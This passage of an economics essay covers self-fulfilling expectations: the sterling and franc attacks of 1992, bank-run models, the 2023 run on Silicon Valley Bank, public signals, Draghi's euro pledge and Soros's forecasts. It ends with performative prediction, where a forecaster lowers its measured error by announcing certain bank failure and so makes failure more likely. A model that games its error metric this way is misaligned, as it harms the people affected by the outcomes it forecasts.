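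Krugman's test was whether a similar attack would have succeeded several months earlier. The 1985 warning and the government's fear of high mortgage rates suggest that it might have, though in June traders could still hope for lower German rates. By the middle of September they had seen Italy devalue and knew that the Bundesbank would do little more. So the peg was probably in the fragile zone on 15 September, but it may have entered it only recently and may have been close to failing even without an attack. In that case the attack determined the date of the devaluation, and perhaps its size, more than whether it would happen. A letter released as HM Treasury's *The Exchange Rate* (2005) calls devaluation "a blessing in disguise", so at least one official seems to have been glad of it afterwards.

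### Why the franc survived

The attack moved to the French franc the day after sterling left. Between 17 and 25 September the Bank of France spent $35 billion, more than one and a half times what the Bank of England had spent on Black Wednesday, and the franc stayed within its band. The Bank of France bought all of this back over the next 23 trading days. Naef calculates that it made a profit of about 1 billion francs, because it had bought francs when they were cheap and sold them after they recovered.

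Naef attributes the difference to commitment. French leaders wanted a single currency for its own sake, and the Germans could not imagine the project without France, so the franc got more German support. Sterling had neither advantage. In Krugman's comparison, breaking the promise would have harmed the French government more, so it would endure more pain before doing it. Traders could work this out, but evidently did not do so until they had sold $35 billion worth of francs.

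The French vote is a less convincing explanation. Naef suggests that pressure on sterling might have eased after French voters narrowly approved the treaty on 20 September. But by his own index, the franc's worst day came two days after the vote. If approval did not stop the attack on the franc, it might not have saved the pound.

The franc's recovery shows that a huge run does not prove a peg was doomed, because the same traders who sold francs soon had to buy them back. But it is not an example of Soros failing to break a currency. *Forbes* reported that he bought francs as well as marks in September 1992, and gained when both rose by about 7%. French officials later accused him of joining "an Anglo-Saxon plot" against the franc, according to The New Republic's *The Speculator*.

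The franc came under pressure again in the summer of 1993, and governments widened the ERM's bands so far that, in Lamont's words, it "virtually ceased to exist for a while". A strong commitment had protected France for less than a year, although the franc avoided a collapse like sterling's.

### A bet that needed little foresight

Soros and Druckenmiller correctly foresaw that Britain could not bear German interest rates for long and that the Bundesbank would not do enough to keep it in the ERM. According to his spokesman, Soros had expected trouble in the ERM since the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. But at Johnson's odds, they would have been right to make the bet even if they had thought it would probably fail. They didn't need to know the date, or whether their own selling would force sterling out. Their skill lay partly in recognizing how little they needed to know, and then in betting far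 more than most people would have dared.

Soros later gave a different motive, telling The Independent that his appeals for Western aid to Russia had gone unheard and that he "deliberately" did "the sterling thing" to create a platform. This may be hindsight, since Jaffe and Machan found him as elusive as ever in the weeks after his success. Whether he planned it or not, he got the platform. The Mail & Guardian thought the sterling bet so obvious that it proved little about his judgement, but argued that his later predictions were self-fulfilling because of the money and reputation behind them. In September 1992 few people outside finance were waiting for his opinion of a currency, but by the following summer traders were ready to sell the franc at a hint from him.

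## Bank runs, and who can start or stop them

On Black Wednesday the Bank of England had to buy every pound offered to it at the floor price, so those who sold early did better than those who waited. An ordinary bank similarly promises to repay its depositors in full, on demand and in the order they ask, although it has lent out most of their money for years. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, Diamond and Dybvig (1983) showed how this promise can destroy a bank even when its loans are good.

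### Why a solvent bank can fail

Diamond (2007) explains the model with an example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*. A hundred people have $1 each. They can put it in an investment that returns $2 after two years but only $1 if they cash it in after one. A quarter of them will need their money after a year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Someone who invests alone therefore ends up with either $1 or $2.

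A bank can pool the money and offer $1.28 to anyone who withdraws after one year, or about $1.81 to anyone who waits for two. On average this pays slightly less than investing alone ($1.68 against $1.75), but cautious people prefer it because it leaves them better off if they need the money early.

The bank can keep its promise if only the 25 people who need their money withdraw it. It cashes in $32 of investments to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, or $1.81 for each of the remaining 75 people, so none of them has a reason to withdraw early.

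Now suppose that 60 people withdraw. The bank has to cash in $76.80, and the remaining $23.20 grows to only $46.40, or $1.16 for each of the 40 who waited. They would have done better to take the $1.28. If a fraction *f* of depositors withdraws, each person who waits gets

2(1 − 1.28*f*) / (1 − *f*),

which falls to 1.28 when *f* is 0.5625. Once more than about 56% withdraw, waiting no longer pays, and 79 withdrawals are enough to empty the bank.

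A prediction that 25 people will withdraw can therefore fulfil itself, and so can a prediction that all 100 will. The 56% mark separates them, like the middle fixed point of the three-depositor bank. That bank drifted towards ruin after a series of small exaggerations, but this one would not, because depositors who can wait still do so if they expect 27%, or even 50%, to withdraw. Anyone who wants to start a run has to push expectations past 56% in one go. Diamond concludes that this takes something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen too. A newspaper story might do it even if many readers know it is wrong, because they can't be sure how everyone else will react. He adds that a bank is safer if its money comes from varied sources with no news in common, and that it used to make sense for a bank to have a large lobby so that passers-by wouldn't see a queue in the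 street.

A run is possible only because the bank pays people who leave early 28 cents more than the $1 they put in. If it gave them back just the $1, those who waited would get $2 however many others left. That would remove any reason to run, but also any reason to use the bank.

### How likely is a panic?

Diamond and Dybvig's model allows both a run and no run, but doesn't give the probability of either. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, used a global game like Morris and Shin's to change the model so that the fundamentals determine which outcome occurs. In their version, the investment may fail, the state of the economy determines how likely that is, and each depositor gets a private reading of that state.

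The cutoff for withdrawing depends on how much the bank promises for early withdrawal. In a simplified version, depositors care only about their average payoff, and a depositor at the cutoff thinks that any number of the 75 patient people, from none to all, is equally likely to withdraw. If the bank promises $1.28, she will wait only if she expects the investment to return at least about $2.77 per dollar. If it promises $1.10, about $1.60 is enough.

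Some of these failures would happen without a panic. A bank that promises $1.28 can't satisfy patient depositors if its investments return less than about $1.41, even when only 25 people withdraw. If the return is between $1.41 and $2.77, the bank fails only because depositors fear that others will withdraw. Diamond's bank, with its return of $2, is in this range. It could get out of the range by cutting its promise to $1.10, which would still give a little protection to people who need their money early. Goldstein and Pauzner use this kind of calculation to relate the chance of a panic to the deposit contract, and find conditions under which banks make people better off despite the risk.

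As with currency pegs, an announcement that depositors know is empty can't change the outcome here, though it might if they had good public information as well as their private readings. American depositors had plenty of public information in March 2023.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its clients deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with 41% at other large banks, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure.

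Selling the bonds early had a cost that Diamond's example leaves out. SVB recorded most of them at the price it had paid, which accounting rules permit if a bank intends to keep its bonds until they mature. If it had sold some of these, it would generally have had to revalue the rest at market prices and report losses on bonds it had not sold.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of its other bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion, and that it planned to raise $2.25 billion by issuing shares. Uninsured depositors took this as a sign of distress and withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March. The bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. Together, the two sums were roughly 85% of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. California's banking regulator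 closed SVB on the morning of 10 March.

Short sellers stood to gain from SVB's decline but had failed to start a run. Short positions in its shares had been growing since April 2022, and on 22 February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that the bank's troubles were attracting short sellers. The Federal Reserve says that concern rose after the article, but the share price stayed fairly stable until 8 March. The run began only after the bank, while trying to repair its finances, disclosed a loss itself, so nobody could dismiss the loss as a rumour.

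The Federal Reserve says that the withdrawals from SVB reflected "fundamental concerns about the bank", whereas Merton's bank was healthy until a false story brought it down. But Krugman's test for currency pegs suggests that belief mattered too. The test is whether a similar attack would have succeeded several months earlier. SVB had repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet heavy withdrawals since July 2022, so a run of the same size would probably have closed it that autumn. It seems to have been in the fragile zone for months before anything set off a run.

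The review also states that social media fuelled the run. The Federal Reserve did not investigate this closely, since the review does not cover events after 8 March (*Preface*, 2023).

### A few large depositors

The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) sets SVB beside other severe American runs.

| Bank and start of run | Deposits insured | Share withdrawn | Time taken |
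|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | 74% | 10% | 16 days |
| Wachovia, September 2008 | 61% | 4% | 19 days |
| Silvergate, late 2022 | 11% | 52% | Possibly a week or less |
| SVB, March 2023 | 6% | 25%, with another 62% due the next day | 1 day |
| Signature, March 2023 | 10% | 20%, with another 9% due the next day | 1 day |
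| First Republic, March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 1 to 2 weeks |

Smartphones explain less of the speed of recent bank runs than one might expect. Large companies could already move money electronically by the late 1970s, and an official described the run on Continental Illinois as "lightning fast". The St. Louis Fed thinks the bigger change was in who the depositors were. Continental's large depositors came from many industries, while SVB's were mostly in one, knew one another and shared investors. SVB's ten largest depositors had an average of $1.3 billion each in the bank. The run on Signature consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million.

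Venture capital firms reportedly advised the SVB depositors they had backed to withdraw their money. Such an adviser may have a large trader's influence without having much money in the bank. In Diamond's example, 25 people withdraw in any case, so 32 more are enough to make waiting a mistake for everyone else. Someone whose advice those 32 people follow could bring down the bank if the other depositors find out or guess what is happening.

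In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential records of payments between banks to look for runs in March 2023. Their main analysis covered 663 banks that sent at least 30 payments a day through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. They counted a bank as having a run if its net outflow on any day from 9 to 14 March was more than five standard deviations above its usual level. By this measure 22 banks had runs, though only SVB and Signature failed that month. Some lost the equivalent of 10% of their assets in a day.

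The total value of payments leaving these banks rose much more than the number of payments, which suggests that a few very large depositors were leaving. A separate system for smaller transfers showed almost no sign of a run by ordinary customers. Fleeing depositors mostly moved their money to the largest banks. Those banks could therefore see which banks were losing deposits, and on Monday 13 March they cut their own payments to them.

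Weak finances made a run more likely, especially low capital and a concentration of uninsured deposits, but many banks with weaker finances did not suffer one. Having publicly traded shares was a strong predictor of a run. Of the 245 banks in the sample with traded shares, 18 (about 7%) suffered one, compared with 4 of the other 418 (about 1%). Cipriani and colleagues take this as evidence that public signals coordinate depositors, since everyone can see a falling share price and know that others see it too. Banks with traded shares may differ in other ways that attract nervous depositors, but the timing of withdrawals is also consistent with coordination by public signals. On Friday 10 March, most of the day's withdrawals from the banks that suffered runs came after the authorities announced that SVB had failed.

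### Attention, rumours and social media

For *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) collected 5.4 million posts about banks on Twitter (now X) from January 2020 to 13 March 2023. They compared banks that users had discussed often before the run with banks discussed rarely. Measuring exposure in advance matters because a bank in trouble attracts posts whether or not the posts do any harm.

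In the August 2025 revision of their paper, Cookson and colleagues estimate that banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run, down from 6.6 points in the June 2023 draft. Banks with more exposure also had larger deposit outflows over the quarter, especially if they had uninsured deposits and bond losses. Heavy Twitter traffic about a bank in the previous four hours predicted further falls in its share price.

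However, share prices are an imperfect guide to runs. Cipriani and colleagues found that of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20%, only nine had a run. The deposit figures are more direct evidence, but they cover a whole quarter, so they can't show what happened hour by hour.

The two versions also differ on which aspect of the posts mattered. The June 2023 draft reported that share prices fell within minutes of negative posts. The revised version finds that attention, not negative sentiment, amplified the risk of a run, particularly when users shared the posts widely.

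Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, found a similar pattern in American banks between 2009 and 2022, when there was no general banking panic. They studied non-core deposits, roughly the large and brokered deposits most likely to leave. When a bank's profits fell, these deposits responded 41% more strongly at banks with medium Twitter attention, and 74% more strongly at banks with high attention, than at banks with low attention. The effect of attention was stronger at banks with few assets they could quickly turn into cash, where depositors have most to fear from others withdrawing. It was also more than three times as large as the effect of negative sentiment. Attention made no such difference when profits were better than normal, so it seems to magnify a weakness rather than create one.

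Gam and colleagues found the effect even at banks that already disclosed a lot, where there was less news to spread. This suggests that attention does more than spread news about a bank's finances faster. They also found that after Twitter doubled the maximum length of posts in November 2017, banks that previously had little exposure attracted more posts, and their non-core deposits became more sensitive to poor results. This makes it less likely that a hidden difference between popular and obscure banks explains the whole pattern.

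If these findings are right, a false or machine-written rumour could damage a weak bank without convincing many people. Depositors would only have to think that others were paying attention to it, as with Diamond's inaccurate newspaper story. Cookson and colleagues found clear cases of misinformation spreading during the 2023 run. But neither study tested the effect of rumours by planting them, and a flood of automated posts that nobody shares might have no effect. Someone spreading a rumour would also need to reach the few companies with hundreds of millions at stake, which can telephone the bank or their investors before they act.

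### What stops a run

In Diamond's example the bank could refuse to pay more than 25 people after the first year. Everyone else would then be sure of $1.81 for waiting and would have no reason to panic, so the bank would never have to refuse anyone. But if 35 people needed their money that year, ten of them would go without. American banks often suspended payments in this way before the government insured deposits, and customers disliked it.

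Deposit insurance promises people their money however many others withdraw. An insured depositor has little reason to act on a rumour, even a true one, which may be why ordinary customers left their money in the bank in March 2023. Diamond argues that governments are better placed than private insurers to make this promise because they can raise taxes to pay for it. A private insurer might fail in the same panic, or would have to hold so much cash that the banking system could no longer fund long-term loans. If depositors believe the promise and the loans are good, nobody runs and the insurance costs nothing.

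A central bank can get a similar result by lending to a bank so that the bank does not have to cash in its investments. Suppose again that 60 people withdraw. The bank pays the first 25 as usual and borrows $44.80, interest-free for simplicity, to pay the other 35. Its remaining investments grow to $136, which leaves $91.20 after it repays the loan. That is more than enough to give each of the 40 people who waited the $1.81 it promised. Depositors who know that the central bank will do this have no reason to run.

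The central bank has to judge whether the bank's investments are good. If they will return only $1.20 per dollar and all 75 patient depositors withdraw, the central bank lends $96 and gets back $81.60. Depositors may also doubt that it will lend at all, since it can usually choose whether to. For that reason, Diamond considers insurance written into law more reliable.

The banks that survived runs in March 2023 did so mainly by borrowing. Cipriani and colleagues found that every bank with a run borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks. Some also borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve. Most borrowed more than they had lost in deposits, and they did not sell bonds to raise cash. By the end of June, the average survivor had recovered its deposits by paying much higher interest rates. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Cipriani and colleagues add that insured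 deposits eventually replaced the uninsured ones these banks had lost.

SVB had not tested its access to the Federal Reserve's emergency loans in 2022 and did not have the necessary collateral in place. The Federal Reserve thinks better preparation would probably not have saved the bank, though it could have made the failure more orderly.

On Sunday 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, including the uninsured ones. Nineteen other banks suffered runs the next day. Cipriani and colleagues found that money left these banks throughout Monday, so the outflows were not just orders placed over the weekend. The guarantee did not formally cover those banks, and large depositors evidently did not want to count on the government extending it. The outflows stopped on Tuesday 14 March as quickly as they had begun, according to Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York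 Fed's research blog. By then the banks had borrowed and the Federal Reserve had set up a new lending programme, so it is hard to say how much the guarantee helped to stop the runs. Cipriani and colleagues can't rule out that the guarantee prevented a slower run by ordinary customers.

Protection of this kind is expensive when the losses are real. First Republic failed on 1 May, and the federal insurer expected the failure to cost its fund about $13 billion, according to Bankrate. Insurance can also make such losses more likely. A bank may take excessive risks if it knows that they won't frighten its depositors into leaving, as an article on the model from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, explains. When insurance removes the fear of a run, regulators have to make banks careful instead. Most depositors at SVB had no insurance, but neither fear of a run nor regulators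 had made the bank careful enough.

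## Public statements that move expectations, and those that fail

Schlesinger's remarks to two newspapers helped drive sterling out of the ERM, and the next day the British government's announcement of 15% interest rates failed to keep it in. Every trader heard both statements, so publicity alone can't explain their different effects.

### What publicity adds to a message

A coordination signal is a visible act or statement that helps people predict what others will do. It depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone has seen it, everyone knows that everyone has seen it, and so on. It differs from ordinary news in how it affects people. If each person received the same message in secret and thought nobody else had, any effect it still had would come from the facts in it. The rest of the effect it has when announced openly comes from its being public.

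In Obstfeld's game with reserves of 10, both traders already know the size of the reserves, and each wants to do whatever the other does. A secret letter repeating the figure to one of them changes nothing. But if a newsreader announces the figure in a worried tone, each trader may suspect that the other is alarmed, and that could be enough to make both sell.

Most public statements also contain some real information. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to match the true state of the world, such as the value of a currency, but also want to stay close to what others do. Everyone sees the same public estimate, and each person also has a private one. The precision of an estimate (one divided by the variance of its error) is α for the public estimate and β for the private ones. People who cared only about being right would give the public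 estimate a weight of α/(α + β). If *r*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of staying close to others, they instead give it a weight of

α / (α + (1 − *r*)β).

Suppose a central banker says that a currency is worth 80, while a trader's own research puts it at 100. The two estimates are equally precise, and the trader cares equally about matching the true value and matching other traders (*r* is 0.5). Her best guess at the true value is 90. But the other traders have also heard the figure of 80. She expects their private estimates to average 90, so she expects their best guesses to average 85, halfway between 80 and 90. She expects them, in turn, to put the average best guess at 82.5, and each further round of this reasoning brings the figure closer to 80. Taking all the rounds into account, she acts as if the currency were worth about 86.7, which gives the public estimate two thirds of the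 weight, though its accuracy warrants only half.

The gap can be much larger. If private estimates are nine times as precise as the public one, the public estimate's accuracy warrants a weight of 10%, but people give it about 53% when *r* is 0.9. This is reasonable within the model, because each person correctly expects the others to lean towards the figure they all know.

A speaker can have great influence while knowing less than the audience, as long as the audience thinks the speaker knows something. If they believe the statement is pure noise, they give it no weight, as with the sunspots (random signals unrelated to economic fundamentals) in Heinemann and Illing's model.

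Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, found the same heightened sensitivity to public information in a wider class of economies with strategic complementarity. The effect reverses when people, like drivers, want to avoid doing what others do. Morris and Shin showed that such people rely too heavily on their private information.

Governments sometimes act as if they worry that markets overreact to public figures. Morris and Shin report that Australia began publishing its trade balance quarterly instead of monthly because officials thought errors in the monthly figures made markets too volatile. They also mention flawed British earnings statistics, which some observers blamed for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998. Neither example shows how much weight people gave the figures, or that they would have given them less if they had received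 them privately.

Morris and Shin also concluded that more precise public information can leave society worse off. Lars Svensson replied in *Social Value of Public Information* (2005) that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. By Morris and Shin's own formula, the harm can occur only if private information is more than eight times as precise as public information. The dispute is about whether publication does more good than harm, and doesn't affect the weight that people give to a public estimate.

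### Forecasts and promises

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero, so it tried to stimulate the economy by talking about future rates instead. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) divides such statements into two kinds. Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, is only a forecast. Odyssean guidance is a public commitment to a future action. It is named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

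If a central bank promises to keep rates at zero for a year after a recovery begins, people who believe it may borrow and spend more today. But once the recovery arrives, the bank will want to raise rates. *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (conference draft, 2012) explains that the temptation to break such a promise is built in, because the bank is promising to do something other than what it would normally prefer. People who foresee this temptation have reason to doubt the promise.

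A forecast can have the opposite of its intended effect. If a central bank says that it expects rates to stay near zero for years, people may conclude that it expects a weak economy, and spend less. Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017), in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, found that Delphic guidance, which forecasts rather than commits, fully explains some puzzling reactions by private forecasters to the Federal Reserve's announcements. They estimate that in the first years after the crisis, a plain policy rule would have produced better results than the guidance. They also find that the Federal Reserve's commitments appear to have helped the economy from late 2011, when it had begun to name dates.

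An audience judges a forecast by what the speaker knows, and a promise by whether the speaker will be able and willing to keep it when the time comes. Schlesinger's interview was persuasive both as a well-informed view of exchange rates and as a hint of what the Bundesbank would do.

### "Whatever it takes"

In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain or Italy might leave the euro and repay its debts in a weaker currency, so they demanded more interest for lending to these countries. Cœuré (2013), in *Outright Monetary Transactions, one year on*, called this a "bad equilibrium", in which the expectation that a country would leave could raise its borrowing costs so far that it had to. In the year to July 2012, Spain's ten-year borrowing costs had risen by 2.5 percentage points relative to Germany's, and Italy's by 2 points. Cœuré argued that neither economy had worsened enough to explain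 this. As a member of the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), he was defending its policy, but he accepted that weak public finances, troubled banks and lost competitiveness were the root causes.

On 26 July 2012 the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told an investment conference in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro", within its mandate, and that this would be enough. The South China Morning Post describes these words as ad-libbed. Most of the speech was closer to a forecast than a promise. He compared the euro to a bumblebee, said the euro area was much stronger than people acknowledged, and called its recent progress extraordinary (Draghi, 2012, *Verbatim of the remarks at the Global Investment Conference*). He also said high borrowing costs for governments fell within the ECB's mandate if they interfered with monetary policy, which suggested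 the bank might buy government bonds.

Spain's two-year borrowing cost fell from 6.9% in late July to below 3% in early September, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2012). Markets Media's *Draghi's Grand Plan to Save Euro Wins Over Markets for Now* reports that Spain's ten-year cost fell from 7.6% to below 5.7% in about six weeks. On 4 October, the ten-year cost was 5.79% for Spain and 5.08% for Italy, according to Treasury & Risk's *ECB Ready to Start Buying Government Bonds* (2012).

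On 2 August the ECB said that it might buy bonds, and on 6 September it published the terms of a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). To separate the effects of the speech and these two announcements from those of other events, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, measured daily changes in borrowing costs on the day of each and the day after, adjusting for surprises in 151 kinds of economic news. They found that the three together cut two-year costs in Italy and Spain by about 2 percentage points and ten-year costs by about 1 point, while French and German costs barely moved. The effect did not fade over a five-day window. Two of the three economists worked at the ECB, but the size of the drop is hard to dispute because the estimates hardly change without the adjustment for other news.

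The terms gave investors good reason to believe the promise. The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set no advance limit on purchases and said the bank would accept the same treatment as other creditors, so private investors did not have to fear that it would be repaid first. The ECB would buy a country's bonds only if the country agreed to strict economic conditions, and it would focus on bonds with one to three years left to run. That focus matches the data, in which two-year borrowing costs fell most. Unlike the Bank of England in 1992, the ECB could create the money it needed for its purchases.

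By November 2017, the ECB had not bought any bonds under its Outright Monetary Transactions programme, according to *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2017). Cœuré compared the programme to insurance that worked without the ECB spending any money, much as deposit insurance costs nothing when it prevents a run.

Under an earlier programme, between May 2010 and February 2012, the ECB had bought the bonds of troubled countries without saying how much it planned to buy, and its holdings reached €219.5 billion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimate that European share prices rose by about 4% in response to the announcements of that programme and by about 13% in response to the three announcements of 2012. Share prices thus rose more in response to an open-ended promise than to a programme under which the ECB spent money. But the earlier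 purchases may have helped make the promise believable, because investors had already seen the ECB buy Spanish and Italian bonds.

It is less clear whether the promise worked by ending fears of a break-up, as the ECB claimed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared bonds in euros with bonds in dollars, which a government could not convert into a new national currency by changing its own law. For the two programmes together, they attribute 37% of the fall in borrowing costs to a lower risk of default, 13% to a lower risk of conversion into a weaker currency, and 50% to an easing of the shortage of investors able or willing to hold the bonds. In Italy, they found no effect from conversion risk. The crisis could still have been self-fulfilling, because fear of default can also raise borrowing costs until a government defaults. The study did not measure how much of the default risk was self-reinforcing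 in this way.

Draghi's prediction that the ECB's efforts would be "enough" came true, but it may not have been self-fulfilling in the strict sense. If investors had doubted him, the ECB could have bought bonds until their prices rose, and he might have been right anyway. Investors who saw this had no reason to wait for the purchases. His statement saved the ECB the expense of buying bonds, but only because the ECB was able to buy them.

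### Hong Kong, August 1998

The authorities in Hong Kong had to spend money to stop speculators in 1998 because a promise to keep the currency peg would not have been enough. Hong Kong had pegged its dollar to the American dollar under a system in which heavy selling of the local currency automatically raises interest rates. Speculators sold Hong Kong dollars and also bet that local shares would fall. They would gain on the currency if the peg broke, and on the shares if it held, because higher interest rates would push share prices down. Even speculators who fully believed the promise could therefore expect to profit from the attack.

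The government countered the second bet by buying shares worth about HK$118 billion (US$15 billion) from 14 to 28 August, and the main share index rose by roughly 18%. The peg survived, and the government later sold many of the shares to the public at a profit.

The purchases also signaled that officials with large reserves were willing to break with Hong Kong's tradition of leaving markets alone. It is hard to say how much this signal mattered. The index fell back on the next trading day. Russia had defaulted during the same fortnight, and the losses forced many hedge funds to reduce their bets around the world, so some speculators might have retreated from Hong Kong anyway.

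### Soros and the rouble

On 13 August 1998, the *Financial Times* published a letter from Soros saying that the crisis in Russia's financial markets had reached its terminal phase. He recommended that Russia devalue the rouble by 15% to 25% and then fix its value under a currency board, a strict kind of peg, with financial help from the richest countries. Russian markets fell sharply that day. On 14 August President Boris Yeltsin promised not to devalue. On 17 August the government let the rouble fall and stopped paying much of its debt.

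Soros's public statement about the rouble looks like a powerful example of a self-fulfilling prediction. He was already famous for his bet against sterling. He also said that he had no short position in the rouble and would lose from a devaluation, so traders had less reason to suspect him of talking the currency down for profit.

But Russia was already close to devaluation and default. The government had to keep borrowing at very high interest rates to repay maturing debts, and an international rescue loan in July had calmed investors only briefly. The rouble may have passed Krugman's test, because a similar push could have succeeded months before. But the debts were mounting, and the letter probably changed the date of the devaluation by days or weeks at most.

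Soros also did not get the limited devaluation with foreign support that he had proposed. The rouble lost more than two thirds of its value by the end of the year, and his funds lost about $2 billion in Russia. If the letter did hasten the crisis, Soros could not control how far it went.

Like Draghi, Yeltsin publicly promised to defend a currency during a panic. Draghi's central bank could create the money it needed, but Russia was running out of dollars, and traders ignored Yeltsin.

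### Soros and the renminbi

In January 2016 Soros told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that a hard landing for the Chinese economy was practically unavoidable, and that he had bet against Asian currencies. Chinese state media treated this as an attack on the renminbi and warned him that he would lose. The renminbi fell 6% to 7% against the dollar that year, without a sudden collapse, and recovered most of the loss in 2017.

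China was under pressure in 2016, and its foreign reserves shrank by about $300 billion that year. But it had begun the year with more than $3 trillion, it could restrict the flow of money out of the country, and the state controlled the largest banks. Anyone who considered joining a speculative attack on the currency could see that it would probably fail.

The episode is a weaker test than it appears, because Soros was mainly forecasting an economic slump and did not call on anyone to sell the renminbi or disclose how much he had sold himself. Still, the episode shows that fame and a record of success were not enough to start a run on a currency with a strong defender.

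### What the believed statements had in common

The successes and failures differ most clearly in the resources behind them. The ECB and Hong Kong could both pay for what they wanted to happen. Russia could not, and Britain in 1992 was unwilling to bear the cost for long. Resources matter less when a statement is meant to push a price down, because the people who believe it do the selling themselves.

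The target also has to be fragile. Spain and Italy could keep paying their debts if interest rates fell, so a promise that lowered rates could be self-fulfilling. Greece was in a worse state, and it defaulted in early 2012 even though the ECB had begun buying its bonds in 2010. A hostile forecast likewise works only against a weak target. The rouble was weak enough, but the renminbi was not.

A stronger opponent can cancel the effect of either kind of statement. In 2016 the Chinese state was far stronger than any speculator, and in 2012 no trader could outsell a central bank that was free to buy without limit. Sellers of sterling learned from Schlesinger's remarks in 1992 that they would probably face no such opponent.

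The evidence that a record of accuracy matters is the weakest. In theory it should be important, because people need some reason to think a speaker is well informed. Soros had a better-known record than almost any other investor, yet his 1998 letter concerned a currency that was probably about to fall anyway, and his 2016 forecast was wrong. Investors believed Draghi even though the ECB's earlier purchases had failed to end the crisis.

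Four conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and these episodes cover only a few. They are also famous, partly because the stakes were so high, and many warnings that nobody acted on have left no record. Draghi and Yeltsin made similar promises with very different resources to back them, which makes comparing them the closest thing here to an experiment. But Russia's finances were also much worse than the euro area's, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the ECB's money would have saved the rouble, or whether Draghi's promise would have worked for a borrower as weak as Russia.

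## Performative stability and performative optimality

Draghi spoke because he wanted a particular outcome. Engineers usually give a forecasting program the narrower goal of minimizing its errors. But if people react to its forecasts, the program may be able to reduce its errors by changing what happens, even though nobody wanted a change. Computer scientists have been developing the theory of this since 2020.

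### Judging a model in the world it produces

Most machine learning treats the source of the data as fixed. A lender fits a model to past loans and assumes that future borrowers will be like past ones. But if the model rates an applicant as risky, the lender may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. The model has then helped produce the data the lender will use to judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the source is fixed in *Performative Prediction*, which founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later reviewed.

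Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model. Using the model produces a distribution of data, D(θ), which describes the cases and outcomes that the lender will go on to see. A loss function measures the model's error on each case. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that some model φ produces. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

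PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θₛ produces:

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ.

A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

The test for stability evaluates every rival model on the data that θₛ produced, whereas the test for optimality evaluates each rival on the data it would have produced itself.

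### How a forecaster can gain by exaggerating

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability θ that a bank will fail, and the announcement makes the actual probability 0.3 + 0.5θ. He starts by announcing 0. After watching many such banks, he sees that 30% fail, so he announces 0.3. The failure rate rises to 45%, so he announces 0.45, then 0.525, then 0.5625. Engineers do much the same when they retrain a model on fresh data. Each round halves the distance to 0.6, where the process settles because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. This forecast is stable and also calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast.

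He measures his error by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. When he announces 0.6, the expected error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24.

If he announces 1 instead, the chance of failure rises to 0.8. He is exactly right about the 80% of banks that fail and completely wrong about the other 20%, so his expected error is 0.20. For any announcement θ, the expected error is 0.3 − 0.1θ, which falls as θ rises, so announcing certain failure is performatively optimal. This forecast has the lowest expected error even though it overstates the risk by 20 percentage points, and it makes failure more likely than the stable forecast would.

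His expected error has two parts. If *q* is the true chance of failure, the first part is *q*(1 − *q*), which measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second is the squared gap between the forecast and *q*. Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 1 raises *q* from 0.6 to 0.8. This adds 0.04 to the second part but takes 0.08 off the first, so he does better. The distinction between stability and optimality was unnecessary in the 1954 papers on public prediction, because their aim was a forecast that matched the outcome exactly and so left no error to reduce.

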